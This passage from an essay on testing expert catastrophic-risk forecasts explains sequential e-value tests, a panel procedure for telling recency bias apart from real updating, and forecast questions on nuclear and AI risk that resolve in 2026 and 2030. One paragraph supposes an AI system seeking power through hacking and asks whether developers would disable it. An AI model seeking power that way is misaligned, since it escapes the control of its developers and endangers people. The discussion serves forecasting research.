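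The result is promising but rests on eight people, who had to judge tiny probabilities very quickly. It also measures the revisions they expect to make, not ones they have made. Experts may also name whatever is in the news at the time of the interview, which could distort a test of recency bias. Interviewing some experts in a quiet year and others after a shock would show whether what they name depends on the news.

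Naming events precisely also prevents arguments later. Another question from the interviews is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million after it seeks power by means such as hacking. The break-ins of July 2026 don't settle this by themselves, because developers must also have tried to disable or destroy such a system. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative events and the risk of near-extinction if each does or doesn't happen, so there is already a public record of such forecasts.

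### Checking results as they arrive

Organisers won't want to wait until 2030 to look at the scores, but looking early can make ordinary statistical tests less reliable. These tests assume that the number of questions was fixed in advance. If organisers check after every result and stop when the forecasts look bad, they are more likely to mistake bad luck for bad forecasting. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated early stopping with common tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and the rate rose as high as 15%.

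Their solution works like a bet. A critic starts with one dollar and bets all of it, question after question, at the odds the forecasts imply. If the forecast is p and the critic thinks the right probability is r, each result changes the critic's money as follows:

event happens: multiply by r/p

event doesn't happen: multiply by (1 − r)/(1 − p)

If the forecasts are right, these bets break even on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to twenty is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Organisers can therefore reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches twenty. Statisticians call the critic's running total an e-value. Suppose an expert gives each of a series of possible border clashes a 20% chance and the critic gives each 5%. Each quiet outcome multiplies the money by 1.19, and each clash divides it by four. Without any clashes, the critic reaches twenty dollars after 18 quiet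 outcomes. A single clash wipes out the gains from about eight quiet outcomes.

A panel can use the same idea to test revisions. If an expert raises a forecast from 10% to 50%, the new forecast has the better expected Brier score only if the true probability is above the midpoint, 30%. A critic who thinks the old forecast was right sets p to 30% and r to 10%. A defender of the revision keeps p at 30% but sets r to 50%, which reverses the bet. Over a series of such revisions, the critic should reach twenty dollars after about 26 questions if the old forecasts were right, and the defender should reach it after about 34 if the new ones were. For rises from 5% to 15%, the numbers are roughly 180 and 245, so the method needs large revisions or many questions.

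To test for recency bias, organisers can keep one account for forecasts made within three months of a shock and another for forecasts made in quiet periods. Henzi and Ziegel's method allows this as long as everyone knows which account a forecast belongs to when the expert makes it. Organisers therefore have to define a shock in advance and can't pick out false alarms afterwards. Two accounts give two chances of a false positive, so the threshold for each should be forty dollars. If only the critic's post-shock account reaches it, the experts are probably overreacting to shocks.

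Testing forecasts as results come in can also reveal errors that cancel out over time. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give the example of a weather forecaster who errs in one direction for half the year and in the opposite direction for the other half. A test at the end of the year may detect no problem, but a test updated throughout the year can detect the first error while it is still occurring. Experts who are too alarmed after a shock and too relaxed later would produce a similar pattern.

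*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) found this kind of failure in statistical models of American, Swiss and euro-area inflation. Some of the more complex models were overconfident during upheavals such as the 2008 financial crisis in America and post-pandemic inflation in the euro area. Tests on the whole record often missed this overconfidence. Simple models, including one that predicted no change, were generally well calibrated.

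These tests are less likely than a conventional test to detect a real fault with the same number of questions. Overlapping forecasts make detection even less likely. If experts make a twelve-month forecast every month, a valid test has to split the forecasts into twelve series, each using every twelfth month. In one version that Grob and colleagues describe, the average of the highest amounts these series have reached must then exceed about 135 dollars instead of twenty. A panel can avoid this problem by scoring questions that don't overlap. The tests also need many outcomes, so panels should apply them to clashes and outbreaks rather than to nuclear war itself.

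### A procedure for a standing panel

Panel organisers should fix the dates of their surveys in advance and add one after any shock that meets the definition. In each survey, experts should privately give forecasts for several horizons, such as the next year, 2030 and 2045, before seeing anyone else's.

When an expert revises a forecast, she should name the evidence and estimate its likelihood ratio. If the revision is much larger than that ratio justifies, she has either overreacted or left something out. Other experts should also estimate the ratio without seeing her forecast, since she might choose one that justifies her revision.

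She should then write down what she expects to forecast at the next survey if none of the listed events happens. Organisers have to ask this separately because the reductions for individual events overlap, so they can't simply add them up. Finally, she should forecast indicators that will resolve within a year or two, so that organisers have something to score.

At the next survey, organisers should ask the same people the same questions and collect their new forecasts before showing them their old ones. Otherwise some forecasters will make the revision they promised just to look consistent. The table shows how to interpret the results.

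| What the panel records | Result that favours new information | Result that favours recency |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Good and bad news of similar strength move it about equally | Alarming news moves it much more than older or reassuring evidence |
| Several horizons | The rise is largest for the period the evidence concerns | Every yearly rate rises alike after a crisis the expert calls temporary |
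| Evidence for a revision | The revision matches the likelihood ratio that other experts give | The revision is much larger than that ratio justifies |
| Expected revision if nothing happens | The forecast falls at about the promised pace | It falls much faster as news coverage fades |
| Indicators | Forecasts made after shocks are as well calibrated as others | Forecasts are too high after shocks |
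| The repeated survey | Forecasts change when the listed evidence changes | Forecasts follow the latest headlines while the listed evidence stays the same |

No single row is decisive. An expert's forecast may fall faster than she said it would because a ceasefire she hadn't listed reduced the danger. A forecast that doesn't fall at all fits neither column well and may just express a settled attitude. Organisers could separate fading alarm from new developments by surveying a random half of the panel straight after a shock and the rest three months later. If the late group has learned nothing reassuring but gives much lower forecasts for the same dates, the early group was probably reacting to the shock's vividness.

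As with the reminder experiment, asking the same people again makes the test far more sensitive. If experts disagree as much as they did in the 2024 nuclear study, and their old and new answers correlate at 0.8, a panel of about 35 would have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of their odds. If the correlation falls to 0.5, as it might over several years, the panel would need about 87 experts. Organisers should recruit more than the test needs, because about half of the XPT's experts dropped out before the end.

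Keeping the wording the same is difficult. Williams and colleagues had to discard a question about democracy because a typographical error led participants to answer different versions of it. Their appendix also gives two different thresholds for a question about the growth of nuclear arsenals, 13,000 warheads in military stockpiles and 15,000 warheads in total. The organisers will need to score the version that participants saw.

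### Checks already on the calendar

Participants in the nuclear study also answered five questions due to resolve in 2026:

- how many nuclear warheads the Federation of American Scientists would count worldwide in its 2026 report
- how many it would count in particular countries
- how many people would die in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025
- how many would die in 2025 in other conflicts involving nuclear-armed states
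- how many countries would have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by January 2026

Outcome data relevant to some of these questions have been published, including Uppsala's count of deaths in Ukraine and SIPRI's estimate of the world's warheads, though the study's warhead questions rely on the Federation's figures rather than SIPRI's. The questions about deaths are the better test of recency bias because participants answered in spring 2024, when the war was prominent in the news. Warhead totals change so slowly that predicting no change should do well.

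The study's other questions resolve in 2030. Besides the events in the table of commitments, they include whether America will have announced its withdrawal from NATO and whether fewer than 500 people will die in fighting between Russia and Ukraine in 2029. The outcomes can also test reciprocal scoring. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the median expert's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. If the worst third also do badly on the 2030 questions, that will be a further reason to discount their high estimates.

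Several XPT questions resolve in 2030 too. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views of long-run risk.

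McCaslin and colleagues propose a more direct test for 2030, when the questions from their interviews begin to resolve. They suggest going back to the forecasters to see whether each one revises their estimate of AI risk as they said they would.
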